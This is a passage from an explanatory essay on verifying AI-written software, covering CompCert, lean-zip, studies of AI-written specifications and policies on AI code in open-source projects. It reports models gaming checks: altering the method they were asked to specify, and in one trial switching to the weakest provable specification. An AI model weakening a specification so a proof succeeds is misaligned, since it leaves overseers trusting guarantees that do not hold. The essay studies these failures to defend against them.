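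CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs, had a similar record. In 2011, researchers reported 325 bugs in eleven C compilers, most of them found by compiling randomly generated programs. They found faults in the optimisation stages of every compiler except CompCert, whose optimisation stages had been proved correct. But six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, which reads the source code, produced wrong programs, including one that treated −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, but the assembler, a separate tool, caught the resulting errors. The researchers tested the latest version for about six years of processor time and couldn't make it produce a wrong program.

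The most relevant case for AI-written code is lean-zip. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the nonprofit that develops Lean had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude wrote the code, ran zlib's existing tests on it and proved several theorems with little human guidance. The main theorem covers any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at every compression level:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

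According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the AI chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof. The limit has nothing to do with compression.

This theorem is easy to read, but on its own it is a weak specification. Two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also doesn't require that other programs can read the compressed files, which is presumably why the tests mattered. And it doesn't cover damaged files that `compress` would never produce.

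In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan used damaged files to look for faults in a verified library. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it attack the library. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the code more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

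It did find two faults outside the proofs. The code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about, used the file size stated in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To reserve space for n bytes of data, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number it could store, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

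The lack of memory errors is impressive, but it is probably due in large part to Lean, which prevents most such errors in any program, even without a theorem. The test looked for crashes and memory faults, so it is weaker evidence that the library always decompresses files correctly.

In all three cases, the faults were outside the proved parts. This helps people with little time to read, because the surrounding parts are often small. Fonseca and colleagues found that the relevant components were a few hundred lines each, and that tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

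### How good AI-written specifications are

Stanford Law School notes that people design the specifications even at StrongDM, where nobody reviews code. If AI also writes the specifications, people need a way to tell whether they are good. Proving that the code meets its specification is not enough, because a specification that requires nothing is easy to meet.

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications of short Java methods that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by six language models. Of these, 22.7% did not constrain the method's result. In another 5.6%, the code differed from the original, usually because the model had altered the method it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% of the specifications were adequate, meaning that they accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs tried and rejected at least three-quarters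 of the wrong ones.

One specification described a method that swaps a letter between upper and lower case. It required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so turning "b" into "Q" was acceptable. It also excluded valid inputs such as "+", which the method should return unchanged.

Several of the six models were old, and newer ones do better. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote adequate specifications for 60% of the methods in one collection and 25% in a harder one. When it could test its drafts against correct and wrong outputs, these figures rose to 75% and 41%, measured on examples it hadn't seen. With the same help, Claude Code also wrote adequate specifications more often, but more of its attempts failed verification. The measure of adequacy is rough. It matched two human raters' verdict on only 67 of 100 specifications.

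These models also wrote their specifications from the code, so the specifications could repeat the code's mistakes. To check whether a program does the right thing, people need a specification based on the original request.

Yang and colleagues had models write specifications for 164 small tasks, giving them a description and a correct program for each. They counted a specification as good if an AI could prove that it accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. The scores ranged from 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These scores probably understate how good the specifications were. Experts had also written and reviewed specifications for the same tasks, and the best AI prover could confirm that the specification accepted every correct example in only 30% of cases. Many of the models' specifications also failed because of formal-language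 errors that a compiler catches at once.

Specifications that look right but leave something out are more dangerous. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of specifications that GPT-5 wrote for Python programs. Of the specifications that accepted the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version.

An AI that has to produce a proof may also weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), a small trial with ten programs, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to switch to the simplest specification when it couldn't prove a complicated one. One way to prevent this is to freeze the specification first, as Philipp's farm did.

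### Tests that expose a weak specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program, by trying examples for which they already know the answer. *SpecRL* (2026) includes a poor specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list. It requires the list to have more than one item and the result to be at least zero. Four kinds of example would reveal different problems with specifications like this:

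| Example to try | Problem it reveals | In the "largest number" specification |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong output | The promise is too weak | Accepts 1,000 as the largest of 3 and 5 |
| A correct output | The promise is wrong | Rejects −3 as the largest of −5 and −3 |
| A valid input | The input rule is too strict | Excludes a list containing only 7 |
| An input the program can't handle | The input rule is too loose | None found: it excludes the empty list |

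Wrong outputs are especially useful for testing a specification because a proof that the code is correct never involves them. *SpecRL* uses a language model to generate plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one, and scores a specification by the share of them it rejects.

Another method is to break the program deliberately and run the verifier again. *MutDafny* (2025) describes how deleting one block of code makes a verified program always return an empty list. The program still passes, so the specification must be incomplete. Fonseca and colleagues built a similar tool that disabled random pieces of IronFleet. Using it, they found the gap in the rule about duplicate requests again, although one function took about 8,000 attempts on average.

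When nobody has a correct program or reliable examples, people can ask an AI to write the specification several times and compare the results. Choosing the most common version is risky because models repeat their mistakes. Dai and colleagues describe a task in which a program must return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 attempts by one model, only five were correct and eight shared a specification that always accepted −1 as an answer, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

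Their solution is to build two small formal languages for each task, designed so that the model can't simply copy the structure of its answer from one to the other. They accept a specification only if a solver proves that the versions in both languages mean the same thing. On two sets of programming tasks, the accepted specifications that allowed all correct outputs rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative method. When the two versions disagree, the original request may be ambiguous, and a person can decide what it should mean.

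Someone still has to read the final specification. In his May slides, de Moura expects AI to draft specifications but leaves it to people to say "yes, this is what I meant." The examples help, because most people will find it easier to judge whether 1,000 is the larger of 3 and 5 than to spot a missing clause in a formula.

### Specifying harm in the physical world

Sorting has an exact definition, but "do no harm" does not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a way to give guarantees for AI that acts in the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be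 a limit on probability:

P(the AI violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest risk people are willing to accept. In the earlier braking example, the world model would contain the car's speed and braking rate, and the specification would be that the car never touches the wall.

The main objection is that the physical world is too complicated to model closely enough. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that formal proofs apply to symbols, and that people lack the models and data to extend them to things such as a new molecule's effect on the human body. Harm is also hard to define. A specification that forbids injuries might still allow an AI to deceive people or make them dependent on it.

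The paper acknowledges that a guarantee is only as good as the world model it relies on. It argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact, allowing for every outcome that people can't rule out, and that a specification for a particular task doesn't have to cover all human values. It also calls for the assumptions to be written down so that others can challenge them.

This works well for the car, whose designers could assume the worst braking rate they expect on ice. It works less well for an AI that gives advice to millions of people, because a model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out almost any advice. The approach therefore looks most promising for machines with a limited job and well-understood physics. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach.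 Its original plan combined tools for writing models and specifications, AI that produces checkable proofs, and trials in areas such as electricity grids.

### Who may change the core

Even a good specification stops protecting people if somebody weakens it. The core therefore needs named owners, and an AI that can propose changes to it should not be able to approve them. The same rule should cover access settings, because a developer could restore the dispenser optimiser's access to patients' names without editing the core code.

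It helps to keep changes to the specification separate from changes to the code. If the specification, its assumptions and the checking tools stay the same, an AI can rewrite the code and people can rely on a new proof for everything the specification covers. If the specification changes, its owners have to read the change. A solver can help by searching for an input x and an output y that meet this condition:

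new(x, y) is true and old(x, y) is false

The new specification allows any such pair, but the old one forbade it. Suppose a developer adds an exception to the dose limit for emergency orders. The search might turn up a tenfold overdose marked "emergency", and the owners could then judge that case instead of imagining it. They can also keep a collection of wrong outputs and check that every new version of the specification still rejects them.

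Proofs need upkeep too. Cedar's developers release a version only when the model, the proofs and the tests comparing the model with the Rust code are up to date. They run about 100 million of these tests every night. De Moura's March slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes changing a 12 to an 11 in the main theorem of a large Lean project and finding that 90% of the code still worked. AI can increasingly repair the rest.

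### Why cores grow

Cores tend to grow because they already have the access that new features need. A developer who wants to show allergy warnings next to the dose may find it easiest to add them to the dispenser's confirmation panel. Small additions like this accumulate. The dispenser's readers have 17,500 lines to keep up with, and their limit is 20,000. If the core grew by 2% a month, it would pass the limit in the seventh month.

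Some growth in the core makes a system safer. After researchers found the bugs in CompCert's front end, its main developer extended the proof to cover more of that code. But when the core grows, its owners should move something else out of it or find more time to read it.

In 1995, the computer scientist Jochen Liedtke proposed a strict rule that a feature belongs inside a microkernel only if the system couldn't do its job with that feature outside. A team can apply the same rule to a core and use an automatic check to reject any change that takes the core over its size limit. The limit should count specifications and settings as well as code, or developers may move complexity out of the code and into those.

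### What open-source projects decided

Open-source projects have had to settle these questions in public, because strangers can now send them large amounts of AI-written code. After debating the matter in 2025, the Linux kernel's developers decided to allow such code if a human reviews it, takes full responsibility for it and adds the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit it. AI agents may not add that line. The developers also ask contributors to name the AI in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

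QEMU's developers, who make a program that imitates other computers, decided in June 2025 to decline AI-generated code, mainly because they doubted that contributors could certify where it came from. A rule adopted in January 2026 requires contributors to LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, to read and review AI-generated work before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it.

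Of these policies, LLVM's comes closest to requiring legibility. Linux's rule makes clear who is responsible, but someone can accept responsibility for code they don't understand. LLVM's reviewers can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, although the contributor could get the answers from an AI too. QEMU's ban avoids that problem only if people obey it, since reviewers often can't tell whether AI wrote the code.

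All three policies apply to a whole project, but a company with a small core could set different rules for different components. It could let AI change the dispenser's stock reports freely and still require the owner of the dose-limit check to explain, without AI help, what each change to that check will do.
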